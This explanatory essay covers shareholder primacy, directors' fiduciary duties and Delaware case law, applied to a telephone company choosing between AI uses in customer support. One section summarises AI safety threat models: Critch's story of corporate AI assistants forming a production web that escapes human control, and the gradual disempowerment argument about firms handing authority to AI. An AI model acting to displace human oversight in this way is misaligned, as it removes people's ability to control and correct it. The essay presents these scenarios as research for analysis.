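# How shareholder primacy and fiduciary duty shape what companies use AI for

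## Who decides what a company asks AI to do

Shareholder primacy is the view that directors and managers should run a company for the financial benefit of its shareholders. Fiduciary duty is the legal duty of someone with power over another's affairs to act loyally and carefully on their behalf. A trustee owes it to the beneficiaries of a trust, a lawyer to a client, and a director to a company. Lawyers have argued since the 1930s about whether a director's duty is simply to make money for shareholders, and the answer varies by country, but people often treat the two ideas as the same. Both are relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because most AI work begins with a request from a company, and nearly everyone who makes such a request in a large company is spending somebody else's money.

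### From the request back to the saver

The head of customer support at a telephone company might tell an AI system to "cut the cost of customer support". The system might answer calls, redraw the staff rota or write a plan for closing two call centres. The law does not treat an AI system as a person, so it has no legal duties of its own. Any duties related to its use fall on the firm that supplies it and the company that uses it.

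As an employee, the head of support must serve the company loyally and follow lawful instructions, and here the instruction came from the chief executive, who has promised the board lower costs. But the head of support owes that loyalty to the company, even though he or she reports to the chief executive. If the chief executive told the head of support to buy the software from a relative at twice the market price, loyalty to the company would conflict with following the instruction. The chief executive owes the company loyalty too. In Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, senior officers owe the same fiduciary duties as directors.

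The board appoints the chief executive, sets their pay and can dismiss them. The directors are also responsible for deciding whether to use AI and for what, because these are questions of strategy, even where a chief information officer or an ethics committee does the preparatory work. American courts usually say directors owe their duty to the company and its shareholders. Under British law, they owe it to the company alone, but the law ties the company's success to the benefit of its members, who in an ordinary business are its shareholders.

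Shareholders elect the directors. In big listed companies, the largest shareholders are usually asset managers, firms that invest and vote shares on behalf of savers, pension schemes and other clients. An asset manager that holds a few per cent of a company owes that company no loyalty and may vote as it likes, but it does owe a duty to its clients. If the client is a pension scheme, the scheme's trustees owe a further duty to its members, who may never have heard of the company and owe no duty to anyone in the chain.

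The nurse's savings are linked to the call centre through the company's shares, but the duties on each side of that shareholding are separate. The directors owe nothing to the nurse personally, and the asset manager owes nothing to the people who answer the phones. Probably nobody has asked the nurse what the money should do. Each party in the chain has to guess what the next one wants, and a financial return is the easiest guess to defend.

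In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025), Strine, a former Chief Justice of Delaware, argues that the incentives of large institutional investors fit badly with the needs of the people whose capital they control. Those people need their savings to grow over decades, and they need decent jobs to have anything to save. They also suffer as taxpayers, consumers and neighbours when companies push costs onto others. Strine argues that institutional investors nevertheless face pressure to focus on short-term profit, and that they pass this pressure on to the companies developing AI. This is an experienced judge's opinion, based largely on Strine's own earlier articles, and the strength of the pressure would need to be measured.

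### Why shareholders, and what they gain

The call-centre staff and the customers on the phone are stakeholders, meaning people affected by a company other than as shareholders. Contracts, employment law and consumer law protect them, but generally nobody in the chain owes them a fiduciary duty.

The usual economic reason for singling out shareholders is that they are the residual claimants, entitled to whatever a solvent company has left after paying its fixed obligations. Suppose the telephone company takes in £100 million a year. It pays £60 million in wages, including £10 million for customer support, then £20 million to suppliers and £5 million in interest. That leaves £15 million before tax. If AI cuts the cost of support to £6 million and nothing else changes, the remainder rises to £19 million, and the whole gain belongs to the shareholders. They also bear the loss if the new system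 drives customers away. Lenders and employees with fixed claims are much less affected either way, at least while the company stays solvent and the employees keep their jobs. The argument is therefore that shareholders have the best reason to want the whole business run well.

Strine dismisses as nonsense one form of the idea behind this, that shareholders profit only once every legitimate claimant has been satisfied. Companies regularly pay out profits, and shareholders often recover more than their entire capital from businesses that never make good the damage their products cause. His examples of harmful products include tobacco, asbestos, opioids and leaded petrol. The arithmetic above still holds, but his objection weakens the inference that a business did some good because its remainder grew. The remainder can also grow when a cost moves to someone who cannot charge the company for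 it, such as a customer who loses an hour to a useless chatbot. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit of a company's activity that falls on others and does not appear in its accounts.

Critics often say that companies exist to accumulate capital, which can mean two things. One is that the company's own capital grows through reinvested profit, as when the telephone company spends the extra £4 million on masts or computing power. The other is that shareholders' wealth grows, meaning the value of their shares plus whatever the company has paid them. Paying the £4 million as a dividend gives shareholders cash but adds nothing to the company's capital. Reinvesting it can increase both, but if the directors spend it on masts that nobody needs, the company owns more equipment and its shareholders are poorer. Shareholder primacy favours accumulation only in the sense of shareholders'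 wealth, so it can mean that directors should shrink the company.

### Where the worry about AI comes from

Writers on AI safety came to the subject of corporate goals indirectly, mainly by asking whether an advanced AI system would have goals of its own. Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that it need not. He described advanced AI as an expanding range of services that perform tasks, and held that practical tasks have natural limits of scope and duration. A translation system may draw on broad knowledge of the world, but its job ends with the text it is given. On this view, "cut the cost of customer support" breaks up into bounded jobs such as answering one call or comparing two rotas, and anything open-ended in the request comes from the people who keep asking. The preface makes the similar point that if the problem of what AI systems might choose to do is fairly tractable,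 attention shifts to what humans might choose to do with them.

Drexler warned of enormous risks from applying broad machine understanding to "unconstrained profit maximization by autonomous corporations", and counted agents that people build to maximise money among the particularly difficult problems. But Drexler expected humans to stay in charge of strategy. Competition would push firms to hand fast, tactical choices to AI, as in high-frequency trading. For slower and larger decisions, a system good enough to decide well could just as easily offer a set of good options, and senior people would have every reason to make the choice themselves. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 Years*, Drexler found that the view of AI as a set of services still fitted practice, but conceded that language models had made general agents look more directly accessible.

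Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, told a story in which the people at the top lose control. Software firms sell a "management assistant" that studies a company's cash flows and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with each other, forming what Critch called a production web, which no longer needs anything from companies outside it. Each company's objective could loosely be described as maximising production in its sector, but its true objective is an opaque network of parameters left over from the years when developers tuned the software for productive business practices. The remaining board members are "concerned and overwhelmed" and cannot tell whether their companies serve humanity or merely appease it. Lawsuits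 fail because the goods are plentiful and cheap. Eventually the companies use up resources that humans need to live.

Competitive pressure drives the events in this story. Critch varied which jobs AI takes over first and how banks and governments respond, to show that the outcome barely depends on who does what. A legal duty to shareholders plays no part in it, and maximising production is different from maximising shareholder return, because a company that maximised output could easily ruin its owners. One reader who admired the post objected that it assumes a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available, whereas big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can rebel. Likewise, if the telephone company could keep its call centres for ten years without going out of business, competition alone would not explain a decision to close them.

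Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well largely because they need people to work in them, and that this tie weakens as AI replaces human labour and judgement. They expect firms to face intense pressure to delegate authority to AI systems, including decisions about investment and suppliers, and think firms that insist on strict human oversight will probably be at a serious disadvantage. Investors will have reason to move capital towards businesses that can grow without people. Companies that build AI already have an incentive to resist some forms of regulation to protect future profits. All of this can happen without a plot by machines or managers, if each follows local incentives.

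On strategy, Kulveit and colleagues expect what Drexler thought unlikely. The central question in their disagreement is whether a human choosing among AI-generated options is slower or makes worse decisions than AI alone. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios like the one Kulveit and colleagues describe for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, raises the issue of legal duty by quoting a 2021 paper by Leggett in a survey of related work. Leggett compared corporations to single-purpose machines and wrote that where regulation is weak, they can find themselves "legally obliged to do harm to human welfare" if shareholders would gain. This is a much stronger claim than any about competition, because a company under competitive pressure can still choose to earn less for as long as it survives, and a legal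 obligation would remove that choice.

### The older debate

Lawyers were arguing over Leggett's premise ninety years earlier. In 1931 the lawyer Adolf Berle wrote that managers hold all their powers for the "ratable benefit of all the shareholders", meaning in proportion to their holdings; TriplePundit's *Benefit Corporations Deep Legal Roots* (2015) quotes the passage. Dodd (1932), in *For Whom Are Corporate Managers Trustees?*, questioned the traditional view that a company is an association of stockholders formed for private gain. He argued that if the company is a real unit, its managers are trustees for an institution and can owe something to employees and the public, whose opinion makes law in the long run. Berle (1932) replied that, historically and as a matter of law, managements had to serve the interests of security holders. He accepted that the claims of labour were gaining recognition,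 but as a cost of industry. Both men saw a danger in managers diverting profit into their own pockets. Some legal historians think that later writers have turned them into founders of camps that neither would recognise.

The best-known statement of the shareholder side is the economist Milton Friedman's *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits* (1970), which calls the corporate executive an employee of the owners, with a direct responsibility to run the business as they desire. Friedman argued that an executive who claims a "social responsibility" must therefore mean to act against the owners' interest, for example by holding down a price to help fight inflation, or by spending more on reducing pollution than the law or the company's own interest requires. Keeping a call centre open out of kindness would be another example. People who use this argument tend to forget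 its limits. Friedman wanted profit-seeking to stay within the basic rules of society, and Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2019), a blog post sympathetic to him, stresses that these include ethical custom as well as law. The executive's duty also depends on what the owners desire, and Friedman's view that this is generally money is a guess about people like the nurse.

In 2001 the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman wrote in *The End of History for Corporate Law* that there was no longer a serious competitor to the view that company law should aim at long-term value for shareholders, and that other groups should look to contracts and regulation for protection. Their thesis is about what the law should aim at, while Friedman's was about what an employee owes an employer, and neither shows that a court would punish a board for keeping its call centres open.

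### Three claims to test

Why, then, does the head of support receive that instruction and not, say, "answer every call within a minute"? There are three candidate explanations.

1. **The law compels profit-maximising uses of AI.** Directors who knew that software could do the work for less, and kept the staff anyway for the staff's sake, would breach their duty. This is Leggett's position. If it is right, companies will ask AI for something else only after legislators change the duty.

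2. **The law permits other uses, but pay and ownership punish them.** The board could lawfully keep the call centres. The chief executive would then miss a bonus, the share price might sag, and asset managers might vote for different directors. Strine's account of investor pressure belongs here. A new statute on directors' duties would change little by itself.

3. **The law leaves the choice open and managers' beliefs decide.** Managers cut costs because they think their duty demands it, or because everyone they trained with would do the same. Companies with the same law and similar owners should then put AI to visibly different uses, depending on who runs them.

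The people who influence how a company uses AI may differ in how free they are to consider goals other than returns. An asset manager could be under a stricter legal duty to seek returns than the directors it votes for. A head of support who has a year to meet a cost target may have less freedom than either, regardless of what the law allows the board to do.

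## What directors owe, and to whom

Leggett's claim that a company can be legally obliged to do harm depends on what its directors owe, and to whom. In Delaware, directors have two fiduciary duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and pay proper attention before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company and its shareholders, not themselves or anyone else. *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (Laster, 2024) gives the fullest recent account of the goal these duties set for directors. Laster, a judge on the Delaware Court of Chancery, which specialises in company disputes, wrote that directors must try to maximise the company's long-term value for the benefit of its shareholders as residual claimants.

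This is a standard of conduct, meaning what the law requires directors to do. When somebody sues, judges apply a separate standard of review. It is usually far more lenient, because the business judgment rule presumes that directors without a conflict of interest acted properly. Much of the disagreement about whether directors have to maximise profit comes from the difference between these two standards.

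### Long-term value

American judges began treating directors as fiduciaries in the early nineteenth century. In an 1832 New York case, the directors of a coal-mining company had used the shareholders' money to speculate in stocks for themselves, and the judge held that directors who misuse a company's funds are personally liable. Laster concluded from this history that shareholders entrust a company with only their money, not their "hopes and dreams". The duty is therefore financial, and it does not depend on who the shareholders are, because shares change hands constantly and a rise in the company's value benefits whoever holds them.

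Shareholders who want to leave can sell their shares but normally cannot demand their money back from the company, and the company has no end date. Delaware judges therefore tell directors to take a long view. Selling the business can still be the best way to create long-term value. A maker of buggy whips, for example, would have served its shareholders well by selling before cars caught on. Paying a dividend can also be the best long-term use of money.

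Directors can spend money on employees, customers or the neighbourhood if they believe this will make the company more valuable, but they cannot break the law for profit. Laster wrote that directors who knowingly do so are disloyal to the company, and rejected the argument by some American law professors that a company may treat a fine as a price and pay it if the offence earns more. Leggett's claim can therefore apply only to harm that the law allows.

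### Two ways to use AI in customer support

Suppose the telephone company is incorporated in Delaware, and its board has two proposals for customer support. Option A replaces most of the staff with AI. It costs $40 million up front, including severance pay, and saves $14 million a year. Option B keeps the staff and gives them AI tools. It costs $12 million up front and brings in $5 million a year through shorter calls and fewer lost customers.

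Money that arrives later is worth less, so the finance department discounts it, here at 8% a year. Over five years the value of each option is:

yearly gain × (1 − 1.08⁻⁵) / 0.08 − up-front cost

The fraction comes to about 3.99, which is what five yearly payments of one dollar are worth today.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Up-front cost | $40m | $12m |
| Yearly gain | $14m | $5m |
| Value over five years | $15.9m | $8.0m |
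| Value over three years | −$3.9m | $0.9m |

On the five-year figures, A is worth almost twice as much as B. But A only overtakes B in the fourth year, so a director who expects the software to need replacing after three years could honestly prefer B. So could a director who thinks losing annoyed customers will reduce profit by more than about $2 million a year, enough to close the gap. Neither would be putting the staff ahead of the shareholders.

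Some losses appear in neither calculation. Suppose A puts 250 people out of work, and each loses $20,000 beyond what severance covers before finding another job, for a total of $5 million. Suppose also that two million callers a year each spend an extra five minutes with the new system. That is about 167,000 hours a year, worth $2.5 million at $15 an hour, or about $10 million over the five years. Subtracting both losses leaves A with a value of about $0.9 million to everyone involved, well below B's $8.0 million if B causes no such losses. The company bears none of these losses unless they lead to consequences such as a strike, a new regulation or customers leaving. Under the standard of conduct, directors should count those consequences for the company, but not the losses themselves.

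### Directors who openly put others first

Henry Ford came close to telling a court that he was running his company for other people. In 1916 he owned 58 per cent of the Ford Motor Company and the brothers John and Horace Dodge owned 10 per cent, according to the statement of facts in *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co*. The company had just made about $60 million in a year and had paid $41 million in special dividends since 1911. Ford suspended the special dividends, cut the price of a car from $440 to $360, and planned to double the size of the factory and build a smelter. He said he wanted to employ more people and help them build up their lives and homes. The Dodges sued to obtain a dividend and stop the expansion.

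Ostrander (1919), in *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co*, wrote for the Michigan Supreme Court that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders". Directors could choose how to pursue that end, but could not replace it with another. The company could build a hospital for its workers, but could not adopt a general plan to benefit mankind at the shareholders' expense. It held nearly $54 million in cash and bonds, and would have nearly $30 million left even if it paid for all the planned building work, about $24 million, at once. The court upheld the trial judge's order to pay a special dividend.

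The court refused to stop the expansion. "The judges are not business experts", Ostrander wrote, and companies often have to plan for a distant future. He also left wages, working hours and prices to the directors, so Ford could go on selling cars at $360. The Dodges did win a payout of the cash that Ford had no immediate plans for.

Ford might have kept the cash too if he had defended his policy differently. Roe (2021) argues in the paper *Dodge v. Ford* that Ford had good commercial reasons for the policy. The company had a very profitable monopoly to protect, needed money for its new River Rouge factory, and paid high wages partly to keep union organisers out. But saying so in court would have damaged the brand.

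A Delaware judge faced a similar argument ninety-one years later. Craigslist, a classified advertising website, had about 34 employees and charged only for job advertisements in some cities and apartment listings in New York. Its founder, Craig Newmark, and its chief executive, James Buckmaster, owned most of the shares. In 2004 eBay bought 28.4 per cent in a $32 million deal that paid the two men $8 million each. Three years later it launched a competing site, as its contract allowed. Newmark and Buckmaster retaliated with three measures, which Chandler (2010) described in *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*. They adopted a rights plan, a defence against takeovers that in this case also stopped eBay selling its whole stake to one buyer. They changed the election rules so that eBay could no longer elect a director by itself. They also offered new shares to any shareholder who gave craigslist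 first refusal on their existing ones. The two men accepted this offer and eBay did not, so eBay's stake fell to 24.9 per cent.

Newmark and Buckmaster said that the rights plan would protect craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths. Chandler did not believe them and found that they had wanted to punish eBay. He also held that directors of a for-profit company could not use a rights plan to defend a policy of not trying to maximise the company's value for shareholders, at least where other shareholders wanted a return. "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that," he wrote. He cancelled the rights plan and the share offer but allowed the new election rules.

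The judgment did not require craigslist to charge for more advertisements. Chandler wrote that, under the business judgment rule, judges would not question a board's rational conclusion that higher pay or a particular culture ultimately promoted shareholder value. The telephone company's board could therefore choose B because experienced staff keep customers. Its position would be much weaker if the minutes recorded that A was better for shareholders and that the directors had chosen B for the employees' sake.

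### When the company is for sale

Directors have much less discretion once they decide to sell the company for cash. In 1985, as part of its defence against a takeover by Pantry Pride, the cosmetics company Revlon gave shareholders notes, a form of debt, in exchange for some of their shares. The notes then lost value. Pantry Pride raised its offer to $56.25 a share and announced that it would beat any rival bid, but the board agreed to sell to the investment firm Forstmann Little for $57.25, on terms that made it hard for Pantry Pride to keep bidding. In return, Forstmann promised to support the value of the notes.

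In *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors had breached their duty of loyalty. Laster explained why the promise to the noteholders mattered. A company that plans to carry on can look after its lenders because it may need to borrow again, so their goodwill benefits shareholders. Once the board had decided on a cash sale, Revlon's shareholders would no longer own part of the company and could gain nothing from the noteholders' goodwill. The noteholders already had their contract, and the directors' job was now to get the best price for shareholders.

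The same reasoning would apply to employees. Suppose one bidder offers $50 a share for the telephone company and promises to keep the call centres, while another offers $51 and intends to carry out Option A. If both bids are equally certain to go through, directors who have decided on a cash sale must take the $51. This is the clearest case in which Delaware law compels a board to accept a more profitable use of AI, though the new owner would carry it out.

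*Trados* concerned a sale that paid the residual claimants nothing. The venture capital firms that backed Trados held preferred shares and had representatives on its board. Preferred shares carry special contractual rights, often including the right to be paid before the ordinary, or common, shareholders. SDL bought the company for $60 million in 2005, and $52.2 million went to the preferred shareholders, according to a note on the case by the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger, *In re Trados Shareholders Litigation* (2013). The common shareholders would have received $2.1 million if the board had not adopted a bonus plan for managers. One common shareholder argued that the directors should have kept Trados independent and tried to make the common shares worth something.

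As Laster explained in *McRitchie*, directors owe no fiduciary duty to protect preferred shareholders' special rights, and where interests conflict they should generally favour the common shareholders. In *In re Trados Incorporated Shareholder Litigation* (2013), the Delaware Court of Chancery found that the board had not handled the company's sale fairly, but that the outcome was fair because the common shares had no economic value before the sale and their owners had lost nothing. Directors who owe a duty to the residual claimants need not keep an unpromising business going in the hope that those claimants will eventually receive something.

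### The diversified shareholder

The nurse's pension scheme probably owns shares in hundreds of companies. Some callers who lose time under Option A will be at work, so their employers will be paying for that time, and the dismissed staff will spend less at other companies. If the scheme owns shares in those businesses too, Option A could make the nurse poorer as an investor even though it raises the telephone company's value.

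James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, based a lawsuit on this idea. He argued that directors owe duties to shareholders and that sensible shareholders diversify. He reasoned that a diversified investor's returns follow the whole market, which over time follows the economy, so directors have to manage a company in whatever way is best for the economy. He also argued that Mark Zuckerberg and the other directors had a conflict of interest because they held so much Meta stock, and should have to prove that their decisions were fair.

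The complaint relied on press reports about leaked company documents. Meta's own research had found that increased use of Instagram made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. After engagement fell, Facebook changed its post-selection algorithm to favour reshared posts. According to internal memos, engagement then rose and the site became "an angrier place", and Zuckerberg refused changes that would have reduced both the harm and engagement. The complaint also compared the $5 billion that Meta's board said the company had spent on safety with the $44 billion it spent on share buybacks in 2021. At this stage of a case, the judge has to assume that such allegations are true. Meta's lawyers replied that its directors did manage the company for the benefit of its shareholders as investors in Meta, and that the law required them to.

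Laster agreed and dismissed the case. He called Meta's approach the single-firm model, in which directors serve shareholders only as investors in that one company. No Delaware judge had explicitly said that directors' duties work this way, so he inferred it from what earlier judges had and had not considered. For example, a diversified investor who owns shares in both the buyer and the target gains little from a high merger price, but judges had never asked about this when deciding whether a merger was fair.

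Courts had also refused to extend fiduciary protection to shareholders in their other roles. In *Riblet v. Nagy* (1996), a chief executive who owned 15 per cent of a company sued its controlling shareholders for dismissing him. The Delaware Supreme Court held that they owed him fiduciary duties as a shareholder but not as an employee. By the same reasoning, a call-centre worker who owns shares in the telephone company has no stronger fiduciary claim against dismissal under Option A than a colleague who owns none.

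Laster took McRitchie's point about externalities seriously, but thought company law was the wrong way to address them. A company can incorporate in any of the fifty states, so if Delaware made directors answer for harm to the whole economy, companies that objected would leave. He preferred regulation, which he thought Delaware supported through its rule against breaking the law for profit. He also relied on an objection by the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock that serving diversified investors can be bad for everybody else. For example, somebody who owns shares in every telephone company would gain if the companies all stopped competing and raised their prices.

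Companies that want a different duty can write one into their charter, the founding document that sets out a company's powers. Laster described three ways to do it:

1. The charter can limit the company's purpose to businesses that benefit diversified investors and do not profit at the economy's expense. A shareholder could then ask a court to declare other business void.
2. It can limit the powers of the company and its directors, so that they may use them only to promote the welfare of diversified investors.
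3. It can redirect the directors' duties themselves. Laster took public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit with other interests, as evidence that Delaware would allow this.

He worded this cautiously, particularly the last two, and was not considering an actual charter of this kind. The idea also would not have helped McRitchie much at Meta, where Zuckerberg owned 13.6 per cent of the shares but controlled a majority of the votes.

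The CLS Blue Sky Blog post *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* accepts that judges cannot force directors to consider diversified investors, but argues that Laster went too far in describing the single-firm model as the only one. Boards already adapt to diversified owners, for instance by avoiding unrelated businesses that would make the company safer, since investors can buy those businesses for themselves. In an older Delaware case, a parent company took nearly all of its Venezuelan subsidiary's profits as dividends, which left the subsidiary unable to pursue opportunities elsewhere, and the court treated this as an ordinary business decision. The post concludes that directors may choose to avoid externalities even at some cost to profit. It is persuasive about what judges will let directors do, but it does not show that Laster was wrong about the goal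 the law sets for directors.

### Is the duty to maximise a myth?

In *The Shareholder Value Myth* (2012), the law professor Lynn Stout argued that American law does not require the directors of an ordinary public company to maximise shareholder value. The business judgment rule protects almost any honest decision, and the duty in *Revlon* to get the best price applies only to certain sales. Stout also treated the famous passage about profit in *Dodge v. Ford* as an off-hand remark, according to the car website Jalopnik.

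The *Dodge* judgment partly supports Stout. The court ordered the dividend because Ford's company had far more cash than its plans required, and it could have done so without discussing the purpose of a corporation. But that discussion was part of Ostrander's reasoning, because he was answering the directors' argument that their motives did not matter. Chandler's remarks about the "Inc." were not essential to his result either, since he had already found that Newmark and Buckmaster acted out of resentment. *Revlon* is harder for Stout to set aside. The directors lost because they had put other people's interests ahead of the shareholders', although, as she said, they were selling the company.

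Strine, then Chief Justice of Delaware, attacked this kind of view in a 2015 article that Laster quoted at length. He accused advocates of corporate social responsibility of pretending that directors have a freedom they lack. Directors must make shareholder welfare "their sole end", he wrote, and may consider other interests only as a means to it. He worried that people who expected directors to protect workers or the environment would neglect the regulation that could actually do so. After retiring he became more sympathetic to changing company law, partly because companies had used their political power to weaken regulation. Even then, he suggested that directors should respect all stakeholders as long as they also tried to advance the shareholders' interests.

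Strine is right about the standard of conduct in Delaware. Nothing in *Revlon*, *eBay* or *McRitchie* allows directors to treat employees' welfare as a goal equal to shareholders' welfare. Stout is right that the duty rarely dictates a particular decision while a company remains in business. A board that chose Option B for the sake of the staff, knowing that it was worse for shareholders, would breach the duty as Strine describes it. But it would probably lose in court only if it admitted this or had a conflict of interest, and most boards could find a believable business reason for B. Leggett's legal obligation therefore exists in Delaware, but when a company is not for sale, it requires directors to aim to benefit shareholders and leaves them wide freedom to decide how.

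### Strine's proposals for AI

In his 2025 article on AI, Strine again relied mainly on rules from outside the company. He proposed that companies should at first be strictly liable when their AI injures people, which means victims would not have to prove carelessness. A company could not defend itself by saying it did not understand how the system worked. Later, the law might allow a defence for companies that could show their AI was safer and more reliable than human decisions alone. To stop companies from avoiding liability through subsidiaries with no money, he would pass liability up the chain of ownership until it reached a business that could pay. If the business at the top could not pay, its individual investors would have to, which would be a major exception to limited liability.

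Under Strine's strict liability rule, the company would have to pay if Option A's system gave a customer wrong advice that led to an injury, so directors loyal only to shareholders would have a reason to prevent it. But courts do not generally award damages for five wasted minutes on the phone or for wages lost after a lawful dismissal, so the customers and dismissed workers in the example would still bear their losses.

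Strine wanted directors to be able to explain how their company uses AI to make money. For example, the directors of a bank that uses AI to approve loans should see the system working from both the loan officer's side and the customer's, and learn what stops it from using race or gender. He thought boards should give this oversight to a committee that knows the industry, because audit committees are busy with the accounts. He also warned that employees will ignore talk of ethics if their pay depends only on sales.

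He wrote that obeying the law and treating stakeholders ethically should come before pure profit. Delaware law already requires directors to put obeying the law before profit. Putting ethical treatment first goes further than his own account of directors' duties, unless it also helps the shareholders in the long run, so it is best read as advice. He also suggested turning the board committee that sets executives' pay into a workforce committee that listens to employees. The support staff could tell such a committee what they thought of Options A and B before the board chose, but they would have no vote.

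## How courts review directors' choices about AI

If the telephone company's board chose Option B, a shareholder who preferred Option A could sue, but would have to overcome the business judgment rule's presumption that the directors were informed and acted in good faith. In practice, the rule mostly determines who has to prove what and at which stage, and most lawsuits against directors end before a judge has compared the options.

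### What a shareholder has to plead

Directors owe their duties to the company, so a claim for breach usually belongs to the company. The board decides whether the company sues, and boards seldom sue their own members. A shareholder can therefore sue on the company's behalf in a derivative suit, and any damages go to the company. In Delaware the shareholder must first ask the board to sue, or give specific facts showing why that would be pointless. The usual reason is that too many of the directors face a serious risk of liability to consider the request impartially. To gather specific facts, shareholders often start by using their right to inspect company records.

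The shareholder must also allege facts that would rebut the presumption. *Why Didn’t the Cubs Have to Play Night Baseball?*, a book chapter on the rule, lists the grounds as fraud, illegality, self-dealing, failure to make an informed decision, and waste of the company's assets. Waste means a deal so one-sided that no sensible businessperson would agree to it. If the shareholder alleges none of these, the judge dismisses the case without considering whether the decision was wise.

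If a shareholder rebuts the presumption, the directors generally have to prove that the transaction was entirely fair, in both how they handled it and its price. The Trados directors handled the company's sale badly but still won, because the common shares had been worth nothing.

Nothing about Option B suggests fraud, illegality or waste. The shareholders would have a much better case if the board had chosen Option A and the chief executive's brother owned the firm selling the software for it.

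### A baseball team without floodlights

By 1966, the Chicago Cubs were the only one of the twenty major-league baseball teams that did not play night games at home. William Shlensky, a lawyer who owned two shares in the team according to Illinois Courts, sued to make it install lights at its stadium, Wrigley Field. The Cubs had lost money on baseball from 1961 to 1965, and Shlensky blamed poor attendance at home games. Philip Wrigley, the president and owner of about 80 per cent of the shares, thought baseball was a daytime sport and that night games would damage the neighbourhood. Shlensky alleged that Wrigley had admitted he was not interested in whether lights would make money.

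In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), an Illinois appeals court upheld the dismissal of Shlensky's suit. The judges themselves suggested business reasons for Wrigley's policy against night games, such as that a declining neighbourhood might put fans off and reduce the value of the stadium. They did not decide whether Wrigley was right, because they saw no fraud, illegality or conflict of interest. They also noted that Shlensky had never alleged that night games would bring a net gain. He had counted the cost of installing lights but not the other costs of playing at night. The nineteen other teams played night games, but directors do not have to copy other companies, even when their own is losing money.

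A telephone company that kept its call centres after all its competitors had automated theirs would be in much the same position. But its directors should not rely on *Shlensky* if they openly put the staff first. The Illinois judges generously found a business reason for a man who had allegedly disclaimed one. In *eBay*, forty-two years later, Chandler held the craigslist directors to what they had said about profit. That case concerned a takeover defence, which Delaware judges examine more strictly than an ordinary business decision. It therefore does not settle what would happen to a board that admitted keeping a call centre for its staff's sake.

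### Careless decisions

In 1980 the directors of Trans Union, a railway wagon leasing company, agreed to sell it for $55 a share after a two-hour meeting. They had heard a twenty-minute presentation by the chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, but seen no study of what the company was worth. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held that they had been grossly negligent, although $55 was well above the market price and the judges did not find that they had acted dishonestly. Directors have to inform themselves "of all material information reasonably available to them" before they decide (quoted in Petrin, 2026, *AI Accountability from the Outside In*).

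The decision alarmed directors, and in 1986 Delaware's legislators added section 102(b)(7) to the state's company statute. It allows a company's charter to waive damages for directors' carelessness, and most large companies have adopted such a waiver. Since 2022, charters have been able to protect senior officers too, though not in derivative suits. The waiver does not cover disloyalty, bad faith, knowing violations of the law or improper personal benefits. A judge can also still block a careless decision before it takes effect.

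If the telephone company's board approved Option A after watching the supplier's demonstration, without asking what severance would cost or whether any other company had used the system, that might well be gross negligence. But if the charter contains a waiver and the staff have already gone, the directors pay nothing. Shareholders' lawyers therefore try to show bad faith, which is much harder. *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026), a note by the law firm Skadden, defines bad faith as "a conscious dereliction of duty" and advises that a shareholder has to plead fairly extreme facts.

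### How small a change in the forecast favours Option B

The finance department's five-year figures put Option A ahead of Option B by $7.9 million. Let L be the profit, in millions of dollars a year, that the company would lose under A because customers dislike the new system and leave. The two options are worth the same when

(14 − L) × 3.99 − 40 = 5 × 3.99 − 12

which gives L = 9 − 28/3.99, or about 2. If the average customer brings in $200 of profit a year, $2 million is 10,000 customers, or one in every 200 of the two million people who call. Nobody could forecast departures that precisely before the system was running.

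Other reasonable assumptions have the same effect. Large software projects often go over budget, and a cautious board might want a higher return from an untried system than the 8% the finance department used.

| What the board assumes | Value of Option A | Value of Option B |
|---|---|---|
| The finance department's figures | $15.9m | $8.0m |
| A loses $2m of profit a year | $7.9m | $8.0m |
| A costs a fifth more to install | $7.9m | $8.0m |
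| Both must earn 20% a year, not 8% | $1.9m | $3.0m |

A board could choose B for the shareholders' benefit if it expected any of these, or A if it expected none. A judge would not decide which forecast was better.

The directors must believe the forecast. If the finance department expected no customers to leave, but an email showed a director asking for a $2 million loss to be included so that the staff could stay, the forecast would be evidence of bad faith. It would also be evidence of bad faith if directors who wanted option A hid a survey of angry customers from their colleagues. Without evidence of bad faith, courts rarely compel or stop a profitable use of AI. A duty to pick the more profitable option is hard to enforce when the directors themselves estimate which option that is.

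### The duty to monitor

Directors also have a duty of oversight, called the *Caremark* duty after a 1996 Delaware case. They breach it if they utterly fail to set up a system of controls, or if they have one and consciously fail to monitor it. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court treated this duty as part of the duty of loyalty. A section 102(b)(7) waiver therefore does not protect directors who breach it, but a shareholder has to show bad faith to prove a breach.

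For years almost nobody won such a case. Then in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a suit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The board had no food safety committee and no regular process for discussing food safety, even though it was the most important issue for a company that sold only food. In a 2023 case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that senior officers also have an oversight duty, generally within their own area. An officer in charge of customer support who knew that an AI system was operating illegally and told nobody could therefore be personally liable.

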